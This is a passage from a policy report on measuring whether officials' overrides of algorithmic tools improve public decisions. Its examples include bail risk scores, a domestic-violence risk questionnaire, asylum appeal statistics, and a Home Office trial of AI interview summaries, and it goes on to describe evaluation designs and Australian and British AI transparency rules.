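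If judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of those released fail to appear in court, the failure rate among the released is 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have failed to appear, because they were in jail. Releasing everyone would have led to between 70 failures (7 per cent), if all 300 had come to court, and 370 failures (37 per cent), if none had.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem*, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label". A statistician might fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) warn in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, that judges may act on things the data don't contain. For example, one of two defendants with identical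 records may have told the judge that he had no intention of coming back.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to score officials' overrides. Suppose a tool had advised the judges on the same 1,000 defendants:

| Tool's recommendation | Judges released | Judges jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Release (750) | 650, of whom 60 failed to appear | 100, outcome unknown |
| Jail (250) | 50, of whom 10 failed to appear | 200, outcome unknown |

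A recommendation to jail someone counts as wrong if the defendant would have appeared in court. Judges overrode 50 of these recommendations, and 40 of the defendants did appear, so the judges caught 40 wrong recommendations. They may also have accepted between 0 and 200 wrong ones. The share of wrong jail recommendations they caught could therefore be anywhere from 17 per cent (40 out of 240) to 100 per cent. For recommendations to release, the court knows what happened when judges accepted them but not when they overrode them.

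### Protection that works

Officials who act on a warning can also change the outcome that the agency would use to check whether the warning was right. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024), in *Judging the algorithm*, describe the case of a woman they call María, who reported her ex-husband to the police in Spain's Basque Country in 2018. Police there use a questionnaire called the EPV to rate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and pass the score to the judge. María's case scored as low risk, but the judge thought the risk was high because the man was stalking her and her daughter, which the EPV did not take into account.

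If a judge in such a case orders the man to stay away and he obeys, the woman comes to no harm. The low score then looks right and the judge looks overcautious, even if the order kept her safe.

Protecting the people a tool flags can make a good tool look useless. Suppose police assess 1,000 women and the tool flags 100 of them as high risk. Without protection, 40 of the 100 would be attacked again, but the police protect them all and only 8 are. Among the 900 women who are neither flagged nor protected, 72 are attacked again. The rate is 8 per cent in both groups, so the flag seems uninformative, even though without protection the flagged women would have been five times as likely as the others to be attacked.

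Outcomes can also mislead an agency about its officers' judgment. An officer who accepts a correct warning and prevents an attack leaves a record that looks like a false alarm. If she rejects the warning and the attack happens, the record shows that the tool was right. An agency that judged its officers by outcomes alone might conclude that they accept bad warnings and reject good ones.

Some interventions instead make a wrong flag look right. If probation officers watch a man more closely because of his score, they are more likely to catch him breaking a rule that others break unnoticed.

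### Rare but severe cases

Even an agency that knows the outcome of every case may learn little from overall accuracy. Clinical psychologists designed the EPV with the Basque police, using 1,081 reported cases, of which the police had classed 269 as severe and 812 as less severe. The tool asks 20 questions and gives a score from 0 to 20, so its designers had to choose the score at which a case would count as severe. The table compares different cutoffs. Valdivia and colleagues took the figures from the designers' publications, except for the accuracy at a cutoff of 12, which is calculated here from the error rates they give.

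| Cutoff | Overall accuracy | Severe cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.7% | 65% |
| 10 (the designers' choice) | 73.1% | 48% |
| 12 | about 78% | 29% |
| 18 | 75.3% | almost none |

At the chosen cutoff, the tool classified 73.1 per cent of cases correctly but missed 140 of the 269 severe ones. A police force that ignored the questionnaire and called every case less severe would have been right more often, in 75.1 per cent of cases, while missing every severe one.

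The designers defended a cutoff of 10 as a reasonable balance, because a lower one would label many more men as severe aggressors. Even at 10, the tool wrongly gave that label to 151 men. Valdivia and colleagues reply that missing a severe case is the more serious error, since it can put a woman's life in danger. That seems right, but the best cutoff also depends on what police and judges do with a high score. A false alarm does fairly little harm if it leads police to offer the woman more help, but more if it leads a judge to restrict the man's movements.

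Police had classed the cases by the violence that had already taken place, so the 140 missed cases are ones where the score didn't match the police judgement, not ones where the tool cleared a woman whose partner then killed her. The figures therefore don't measure how well the tool predicts the next attack. They also probably overstate its accuracy, because the designers tested it on the same cases they had used to choose the questions. The designers changed the scoring in 2010, so the figures describe the original version.

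### Who appeals?

Appeals can provide a check on decisions that depend on a legal test, but only on the ones people appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and the tribunal overturns 80 of the refusals. That doesn't mean 80 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, because nobody has checked the other 900. The agency's error rate could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if all of those were right, to 98 per cent, if all were wrong.

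Recent American figures are very close to this example. Medicare Advantage consists of private health plans that the US government pays to cover mainly older people, and the insurers often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that people appealed 11.5 per cent of that year's denials, and that insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials. On those figures, the share of all denials that were at least partly wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent. The figures include denials made without software.

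Neither extreme is likely. People with strong cases are probably more willing to appeal, in which case the true error rate is below 80 per cent. But some people with strong cases will be too ill to appeal, or won't know that they can. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor sent in a missing document, as Michigan's reviewers reversed some fraud findings after claimants supplied new information.

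The share of appeals that succeed can also change when the quality of decisions hasn't. Say 200 of an agency's 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 100 people appeal and 80 of them are right, the success rate is 80 per cent. The agency then makes appealing easier, and 300 people appeal, of whom 150 are right. The success rate falls to 50 per cent, which looks like an improvement even though 200 refusals are still wrong. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, so comparisons of its appeal success rates over time need care.

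In British asylum appeals, withdrawals also make it hard to tell how many refusals failed. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* reports that tribunals decided 49 per cent of the appeals concluded between July and September 2025, and found for the claimant in 39 per cent of those. Another 37 per cent ended because one side withdrew. So of every 100 appeals, claimants won about 19 at a hearing. If the Home Office had given way in every withdrawn case, the refusal would have failed in 56 of the 100. The true number is somewhere between 19 and 56, but the Home Office does not publish the reasons for withdrawals.

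Appeals also miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, because nobody appeals against being granted asylum. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team sampled 47 grants and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that these grants were therefore likely to be incorrect, though he cautions that this was one limited exercise. Some of the 37 people may well have been refugees whose cases officials had not properly established.

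### Reviewers who disagree

An agency can avoid the bias in appeals by having experts re-examine a sample of all its decisions. The Home Office does this with a scoring system called Calibre. In the 12 months to October 2025, reviewers rated 54 per cent of asylum decisions satisfactory, with at most minor errors. They found more serious errors in another 40 per cent but thought the outcome was correct. The remaining 6 per cent were "probably wrong" or contained a critical error on a matter such as safeguarding.

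The department could use these scores to report that 54 per cent of its decisions were satisfactory or that 94 per cent were correct. The blog post argues that the implied error rate of 6 per cent is implausibly low, given how many appeals tribunals uphold. The comparison offers some support for this argument, but the 6 per cent covers grants as well as refusals, and tribunals may hear evidence that the official never had.

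It isn't clear how reliable the reviewers are. Senior caseworkers check the specialists who review decisions, and only 38 per cent of these second checks on decisions gave a satisfactory score. The second checks may have covered harder cases, so this figure doesn't show how often two reviewers disagree about the same file. The records also have problems. Tuckett reports that the Home Office's own analysis for the same 12 months put the satisfactory share at 62 per cent instead of 54, and that his inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

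Reviewers' mistakes matter most when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose 6 per cent of decisions are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of both the right and the wrong decisions. In every 1,000 decisions, they will correctly mark 57 of the 60 wrong ones as wrong, but they will also mark 47 of the 940 right ones as wrong. The agency will report an error rate of 10.4 per cent, and nearly half of the decisions it calls wrong will be right.

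A tribunal ruling would provide an outside opinion, but it takes a long time. In 2025 British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. Tuckett found that asylum decision-makers who left the role typically did so after about 11 months, so many would have gone before a tribunal ruled on their work. Since changing computer systems, the Home Office had also been unable to give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes. An agency may also have replaced its AI tool by the time it learns how well the old version worked.

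### An error in a summary

Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office tested a tool that uses a large language model to summarise them. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had the summaries with a smaller group who did not. Those with summaries took 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, less to review a transcript. Specialists had read every summary first and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or left something out.

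If a tool produces faulty summaries in 90 of 1,000 cases, or 9 per cent, those faults could lead to anywhere from 0 to 90 wrong decisions. For example, a summary might omit a claimant's account of her arrest. The official may still find the arrest in the transcript, or the claim may succeed anyway because of other evidence. The omission changes the decision only if the official misses the arrest and would have decided differently had they known about it.

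Ministers rely on the official to catch such errors. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that officials saved the 23 minutes on reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. His objection has some merit but is probably too strong, because users told the Home Office that the summary served as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the full record faster without skipping any of it. The evaluation did not measure how much of the transcript officials read.

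The Home Office compared the quality of decisions made with and without the tool. Reviewers used Calibre to check a sample from each group and upheld a similar proportion, and the department concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the comparison did not test what officials do when they receive one. Officials also logged only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Even if reviewers had checked them all, they could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in the share of sound decisions.

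To find out whether officials relied on the tool too much, the Home Office interviewed 11 of them. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are not very good at judging this about themselves. The worst summaries had also been removed, so these officials had less to be misled by. Only 26 users replied to a survey, and six of them (23 per cent) said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

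The tool went live in April 2026, and specialists no longer read every summary before an official uses it. Illingworth reports that they have checked 203 summaries since then and failed 45, or 22 per cent. The 56 summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 failed, or 15 per cent of the 203 checked.

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out that these rates are higher than in the pilot. But the tool may not have become worse, because the specialists seem to have used different standards. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth explains that after the launch, they failed a summary if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored badly for consistency. They also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail because of a poor score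 for that.

The group also complains that the specialists checked only about 0.3 per cent of the summaries. The share checked matters less than whether the sample was random, because a random sample of 203 gives an error rate to within about five or six percentage points, whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But with so few checks, almost every faulty summary now reaches an official, and officials seldom report the faults. An inbox for reporting problems received seven messages in four months.

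Claimants are best placed to notice that a summary has left out something important, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that it used AI. It also hasn't published how officials decided the claims behind the 30 summaries that failed the second review.

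## Which study designs can link overrides to accuracy?

An agency can count overrides from its own logs. To find out whether those overrides improved decisions, it also has to know which recommendations were wrong and, ideally, what its officials would have decided without the AI. Several study designs can provide this information, and some cost far more than others.

### Blind re-review

The most direct method is to have experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first official's decision. The agency treats their answers as the reference decisions and compares them with the recommendations and the original decisions to calculate the catch rate, the false override rate and the share of final decisions that were wrong.

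Reviewers who see the recommendation may be swayed by it, just as the official was. If both accept a plausible but wrong recommendation, the agency will record it as right. The catch rate will then look too high, because it will mostly cover mistakes that are easy to spot. The Home Office's Calibre reviews of asylum decisions have a related weakness, because the reviewers can see the decision they are marking.

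Blind re-review also works only if the file contains what a reviewer needs. When Spanish police accepted VioGén's low risk rating for Lobna Hemid, the officer may never have collected the evidence that contradicted it. A reviewer who read the same file would probably have agreed with the rating. To catch such errors, reviewers would have to interview some people again, which costs much more and may distress the people interviewed.

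The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests auditing a set share of decision logs, such as 10 per cent, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also suggests that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects. Some benefit programmes already have to re-check random samples by law.

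### How many cases must reviewers check?

A fixed share such as 10 per cent is a poor guide to sample size, because the precision of a catch rate depends on how many wrong recommendations the sample contains. The usual formula for the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ d²

Here c is the catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. An agency that doesn't yet know its catch rate should assume 50 per cent, the value that requires the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is then about 96 wrong recommendations.

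Nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so reviewers must check enough cases to find 96 wrong ones. That takes about 960 reviews if the tool errs in 10 per cent of cases, and about 9,600 if it errs in 1 per cent. At an hour per case, one full-time reviewer would need about seven months for 960 reviews and about six years for 9,600. A margin of error of 5 points would require four times as many reviews. An agency that wants separate catch rates for recommendations to pay and to refuse needs 96 wrong recommendations of each kind.

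Agencies can review fewer cases by sampling overrides at a higher rate than acceptances. Suppose officials decide 10,000 claims. They override 500 recommendations, of which 250 were wrong, and accept another 750 wrong ones, so the catch rate is 25 per cent. A simple random sample would need about 720 cases to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, but 60 randomly chosen overrides and 200 randomly chosen acceptances would do about as well. The agency would have to weight the two groups by their shares of all claims when it combined them.

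When a tool is rarely wrong, reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimated share of its errors that officials catch, and a larger sample doesn't correct for this. Suppose a tool errs in 1 per cent of 9,600 cases, and officials override half of the wrong recommendations and 1 per cent of the right ones. If reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of cases, they will mark about 566 recommendations as wrong, of which about 475 were right. Officials will have accepted nearly all of those 475, so they will appear to catch 9 per cent of errors instead of 50. Sending the 566 to a second blind reviewer, who makes mistakes at the same rate but independently of the first, would raise the estimate to about 39 per cent.

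The ICO expects organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size and target accuracy when they plan such tests. How often they should repeat the tests is less clear. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. They think a checklist may certify oversight that doesn't work, but that experiments need specialist staff and may need repeating whenever the software or personnel change. As one compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only where the checklist's results are unclear.

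### Recording the official's view first

Re-reviewing decisions shows which errors officials let through, but not whether the tool caused those errors. To find that out, the agency also needs a record of what officials decided before they saw the tool's recommendation. The software should lock that first decision so nobody can edit it later.

This requires an even larger sample, because a wrong recommendation can mislead only an official whose first decision was right. In the earlier example of Office A, the tool was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and officials' first decisions were right in 60 of those. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often officials keep a right answer when the tool is wrong, the agency would need about 96 cases like those 60, and therefore about 1,600 reviews.

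It also assumes that officials take the first decision seriously. If they know that a recommendation is coming, they may enter a quick guess, and the tool will seem to correct mistakes they would not have made on their own. The EDPS suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the system at all, which would check for this. If officials get far more cases right in those tests than in their first decisions, the first decisions were probably careless.

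The main drawback is the extra work, which an agency could limit by using the procedure in a random sample of cases, such as one in twenty. Most published examples come from experiments such as Green and Chen's.

### Running the tool silently

An agency can also run a tool on live cases and hide its output from the officials deciding them. This shows how often officials reach the same decision as the tool on their own, but it doesn't measure overrides, because officials can't override advice they haven't seen.

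In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a risk score and a bail recommendation for every arrested person, but showed them to the judge in only half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge saw it, and 70 per cent of the time when the judge didn't. So the acceptance rate was about 75 per cent, but seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only five or six decisions in every hundred.

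Silent running, in which officials don't see the tool's output, costs little beyond the software because officials work as usual. Its results may not apply to live use if officials supply the tool's inputs. Some Polish job-centre clerks chose their answers to get the profile they wanted, which they would have had no reason to do if the profile had been hidden from them.

### Planting cases with known answers

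Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with fake threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of items such as guns into screeners' X-ray images and records how the screeners respond. Real weapons are so rare that a supervisor could otherwise wait years to learn whether a particular screener would notice one.

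A benefits agency could do the same by adding invented claims with incorrect recommendations to its officials' queues. It would need only 96 such claims to estimate the share of incorrect recommendations that officials catch to within 10 percentage points, even if the live tool errs in only 1 per cent of cases. It should also add invented claims with correct recommendations, to measure how often officials wrongly override them. The EDPS recommends running such tests regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

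The result applies only to the kinds of error that were planted. If the planted claims contain obvious contradictions, officials will catch a larger share of them than of the tool's real mistakes. An agency can reduce this problem by copying errors that blind re-review has already found. Officials must also be unable to tell which claims were planted, and this is harder to achieve with a long case file than with an X-ray image. Even at airports, some of the projected images look artificial.

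People tend to miss rare events, so planting more errors may make officials more watchful. That is useful if the agency keeps doing it, but a one-off test could overstate how well officials catch errors in an ordinary month.

Planted cases work less well for judging individual officials. Data from one European airport suggest that a screener has to see about 100 projected images before her score is reasonably reliable. For a caseworker who decides five claims a day, 100 invented claims would take up 20 working days.

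### Showing the score in half the cases

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County that tested whether a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), changed judges' bail decisions. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the score and a recommendation if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers.

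The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to rate, from one to six, their risk of missing court and their risk of being arrested again. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release on a signed promise to return). The judge always had a police account of the arrest and could ignore the recommendation. The table gives interim results for 1,891 people, with percentages calculated from counts published by Imai and Ben-Michael's teams.

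| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Released on a signature bond, then committed a new offence | 22.4% of all cases | 21.3% of all cases |

Judges who saw the score gave cash bail more often to people for whom the tool recommended it and less often to others. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the score appears to have had no effect in the top row.

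To find out whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Selective labels hide the second kind. But everyone who would offend on a signature bond either gets one and offends, or gets cash bail instead. If q is the share of people who would offend on a signature bond, it follows that:

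share of decisions that are mistakes = 2 × (share released who then offend) + (share given cash bail) − q

Nobody knows q, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. On the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper, the mistake rate was just under 2 percentage points lower for judges who saw the score, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the calculation and slightly updated data, and found no significant difference. The score may not have improved accuracy, but on the simple calculation, a trial this size could easily have missed a 5-point improvement.

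The researchers also estimated how the score would have done alone, although judges made every decision in the trial. The score's recommendation is known for everyone, but not how 159 people would have behaved on the signature bond it recommended, because the judge gave them cash bail instead. Considering every possible outcome for people like these gives a range for the score's mistakes. Across that whole range, the score alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than judges did, with or without its help. Judges working without the score did better than the score alone if one needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

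This is partly because the tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, while judges imposed it on 25 per cent. The recommendations depended on how much risk the county was willing to tolerate, so a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 make the same decisions. It too imposed more needless bail than the judges, though newer models have long since surpassed it.

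It is useful to compare officials alone, the AI alone, and officials using the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies that the experiments may understate what people can achieve with AI if participants never learn whether their answers were right. A trial in a working agency could include that feedback.

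### What the full Dane County trial found

The trial randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which gives the final results, reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new offences, for example, 58 per cent received a signature bond when the score was not provided and 45 per cent when it was. Yet 28 per cent of all those in the group with scores committed a new offence, against 27 per cent in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

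Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA was not very good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that the choice of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If that is right, even much better bail decisions would hardly have reduced offending. An agency that judged overrides only by whether total offending fell might wrongly conclude that the overrides were all equally good.

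The statistical method assumes that the score affects what defendants do only by changing the judge's decision. This is plausible but not certain, because the lawyers on both sides saw the score too, and a defence lawyer might have warned a client about it. The same judges also handled cases with and without scores. If they learned from the scores and applied that to cases without them, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

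A change in the rules can sometimes replace an experiment. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She suggests that judges may have felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong. If so, they were deferring to the algorithm in a sense, but not necessarily because they believed it was right.

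### Comparing officials who get similar cases

Many agencies assign cases more or less by chance, and researchers can use this without withholding recommendations from any official. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 judges worked rotating shifts. All the judges saw an algorithm's recommendations, and they overrode 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

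Angelova and colleagues asked whether each judge did better than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants. Fixing the share matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, which is a policy difference rather than a mistake. Her overrides add value by this measure only if fewer of the people she releases miss court or are arrested again than would have under the algorithm.

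The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of her defendants, and the algorithm would have released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Among those low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80 per cent see 12 per cent go on to misconduct, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. Extending that trend suggests that a judge who released them all would see 14 per cent, so that is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate. If the actual rate among the people the first judge released is 16 per cent, her choices have added 2 percentage points.

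On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, so override rates would not have shown which judges were better. The better judges made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs noted by court staff. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

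The worse judges, but not the better ones, also reacted to irrelevant cases. After the worse judges heard about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points over their next few shifts, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

These findings depend on cases being assigned to judges nearly at random and on the judges having only the aim the law gave them, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. Without near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. The results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the worse judges were just pursuing other goals. The findings also rely on extrapolating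 to 100 per cent release, which is more trustworthy where some judges already release nearly everyone.

The method needs no new data collection if an agency already records outcomes and who decided each case. But it needs many officials and many cases, and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good and bad ones reliably. An agency could use the method to learn whether most of its overrides do harm, but the estimates would be weak grounds for disciplining individual officials.

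Judges mostly did worse than the algorithm in one bail study and better in the other, but the studies made different comparisons and tested different tools. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as the judge did, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated it on its own, harsher recommendations. The mid-Atlantic city's score predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated algorithms, while Dane County's seems to have been weak. An agency therefore can't rely on either study to tell whether its own officials' overrides help.

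Pressure on officials can also change how often they follow a tool without improving the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed.

### Is it fair to withhold advice or plant cases?

A trial like Dane County's treats people differently according to a case number. If the score helps judges, withholding it will mean that some defendants are jailed needlessly and some people are hurt by someone who should have been detained. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether the score helps until it is tested, and that everyone still gets a judge with the ordinary evidence. Harvard's ethics board approved the Dane County trial, and the final results showed neither benefit nor harm from the score.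 Giving the untested score to every judge would also have been an experiment, but without a comparison group it would have revealed little about the score's effects.

This reply is weaker for a tool that already protects people. Hiding a high VioGén score from the officer deciding how to guard a woman would be hard to justify, given the evidence that the scores carry some information. Police could instead have the officer record an assessment first, then see the score before acting. They would learn how the score changes the officer's mind without any woman losing its protection. Silent running raises a similar problem if the hidden tool flags someone as being in danger. The agency should then have someone read the urgent flags and act on them, even though this would spoil some of the data.

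People in a trial may also object that nobody told them about it. Agencies can announce the trial, but telling each defendant whether the judge saw a score could change how that defendant behaves, and the statistical method assumes it doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be a public notice describing the design and safeguards, with individual results released after the trial.

Planted cases are easy to defend if the claimants are invented. Attaching a false recommendation to a real person's claim is hard to defend, because an official who missed the error might stop that person's benefits. The EDPS therefore limits such tests to situations where they don't affect individuals or harm operators' performance. The agency must also stop an invented claim before it triggers a payment or a letter. Real claimants still wait a little longer while officials work on the fake ones, but 96 extra claims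 are a small burden on an office that handles thousands.

Staff may see planted cases as a trap. Telling them that the programme exists, but not which cases are fake, removes most of the deception. Using the results to improve training and the tool, instead of to punish individuals, should also make officials less likely to override good recommendations just to be safe.

Re-review seems the least troubling design because it happens after the decision. But if a reviewer finds that the agency wrongly refused someone a benefit, the agency should reopen the case. That makes each review more expensive, and some managers may prefer not to conduct them.

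## What do Australian and British transparency statements tell the public?

Australia and the United Kingdom both require many public bodies to publish information about the AI they use. An Australian agency publishes one transparency statement about its overall use of AI, while a British body publishes a separate record for each tool. Neither government asks for figures on how often officials accept or override a tool's output. The British template includes a question about how well each tool performs, but public bodies choose how to measure performance.

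### What Australian agencies must publish

Australia has no law specifically about how federal agencies use AI. Agencies instead follow a policy that the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issued in 2024. It required them to appoint an official accountable for AI and to publish a transparency statement by 28 February 2025. The policy binds government departments and many other federal bodies, but not defence or intelligence agencies.

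The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires an agency to explain why it uses AI, or why it doesn't, and to classify its uses under set headings such as workplace productivity. The agency must say whether the public deals directly with AI or its outputs, and whether AI may significantly affect them. It must also outline how it monitors its systems to keep them working effectively, describe the safeguards that protect staff and the public, and update its statement at least once a year.

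The DTA doesn't require agencies to list individual tools, and it doesn't ask for figures. An agency could probably meet the monitoring requirement by writing that it regularly reviews its AI systems to make sure they perform as intended. Readers would not learn which systems it had reviewed or what it had found.

The original Standard asked agencies to classify uses in which the public might interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". The current version drops those three words and covers interaction and effects separately. Agencies must therefore now mention a tool that significantly affects people even if an official checks every output. This is an improvement, because the official's check may not work, but agencies no longer have to say which uses lack human review.

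The government strengthened the policy in December 2025. Agencies must now assess each new use of AI (and eventually existing uses), keep a register of the uses within the policy's scope, and name someone accountable for each. An agency with such a register at least knows which tools it would need acceptance rates for, but it doesn't have to publish the register.

### Two studies of the Australian statements

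Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, examined 110 statements published under the original Standard. Fourteen said that the agency used no AI, and another five were too vague to show whether it did. Fourteen of the 110 did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

Another 19 statements repeated or paraphrased the Standard. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it did not use AI in ways the public "may directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the Treasury's AI has no significant effect on anyone, or that it does affect people but an official looks at the output first. In the second case, readers would want to know how often the official changes the output. Weatherall and colleagues blame the Standard's drafting, which let agencies comply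 literally while revealing very little.

Agencies that don't comply face no penalty, and courts are unlikely to enforce the policy. In November 2025 the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies it considered bound by the policy. It apparently regarded all of them as compliant, but one had stopped operating in 2014, and the researchers could find neither its website nor its statement. They also found no statement for 30 other bodies that the policy might cover.

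The DTA has since adopted one of their recommendations by linking to the statements from one page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, which it last updated on 26 March 2026. The page lists mandatory and voluntary statements separately. But the DTA says it does not validate any of them, whereas Weatherall and colleagues wanted someone to check that each statement was at least minimally informative.

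In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted the 2,923 sentences of 101 statements by topic and found monitoring measures in 92 per cent of the statements. This seems at first much more favourable than the result of Weatherall and colleagues, who had reported that "very few" statements set out how the agency monitored or evaluated its AI.

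Both findings can be true, because the two teams looked for different things. Pan and colleagues counted a statement if at least one passage could be read as about monitoring, which they defined broadly enough to include measures that protect the public. A single sentence promising regular reviews would count. Weatherall and colleagues looked for an account of the monitoring process. Their finding of "very few" is less solid than their other findings, because they give no number and did not systematically code for monitoring.

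Pan and colleagues describe a similar gap. They found that agencies generally confirm that a human oversees the AI but don't explain how, and they mention intervention rates among the missing details. Services Australia, which pays federal benefits, says that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. A claimant can't learn from this how often the human disagrees with whatever software the agency does use.

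Some of that software may not appear in the statements. Pan and colleagues report that agencies consistently exclude systems that follow fixed rules, reasoning that such systems don't infer anything from data. The Australian Taxation Office says it does not consider "rules-based analytics" to be AI. An agency that took this view could run a rule-based system like Michigan's MiDAS without mentioning it in its statement. Pan and colleagues add that an agency could also derive rules from data and then freeze them. The system would then fall outside the definition of AI, even though any flaws in the data would remain.

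A new requirement may fill part of this gap. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy legislation, including many federal agencies, must publish information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The requirement is law, unlike the DTA's policy, and it could cover some of the rule-based systems that transparency statements leave out, because it applies to automated decisions and not specifically to AI. But an agency could presumably describe its automated decisions without saying how many were wrong.

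### The British recording standard

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for journalists, researchers and other specialists.

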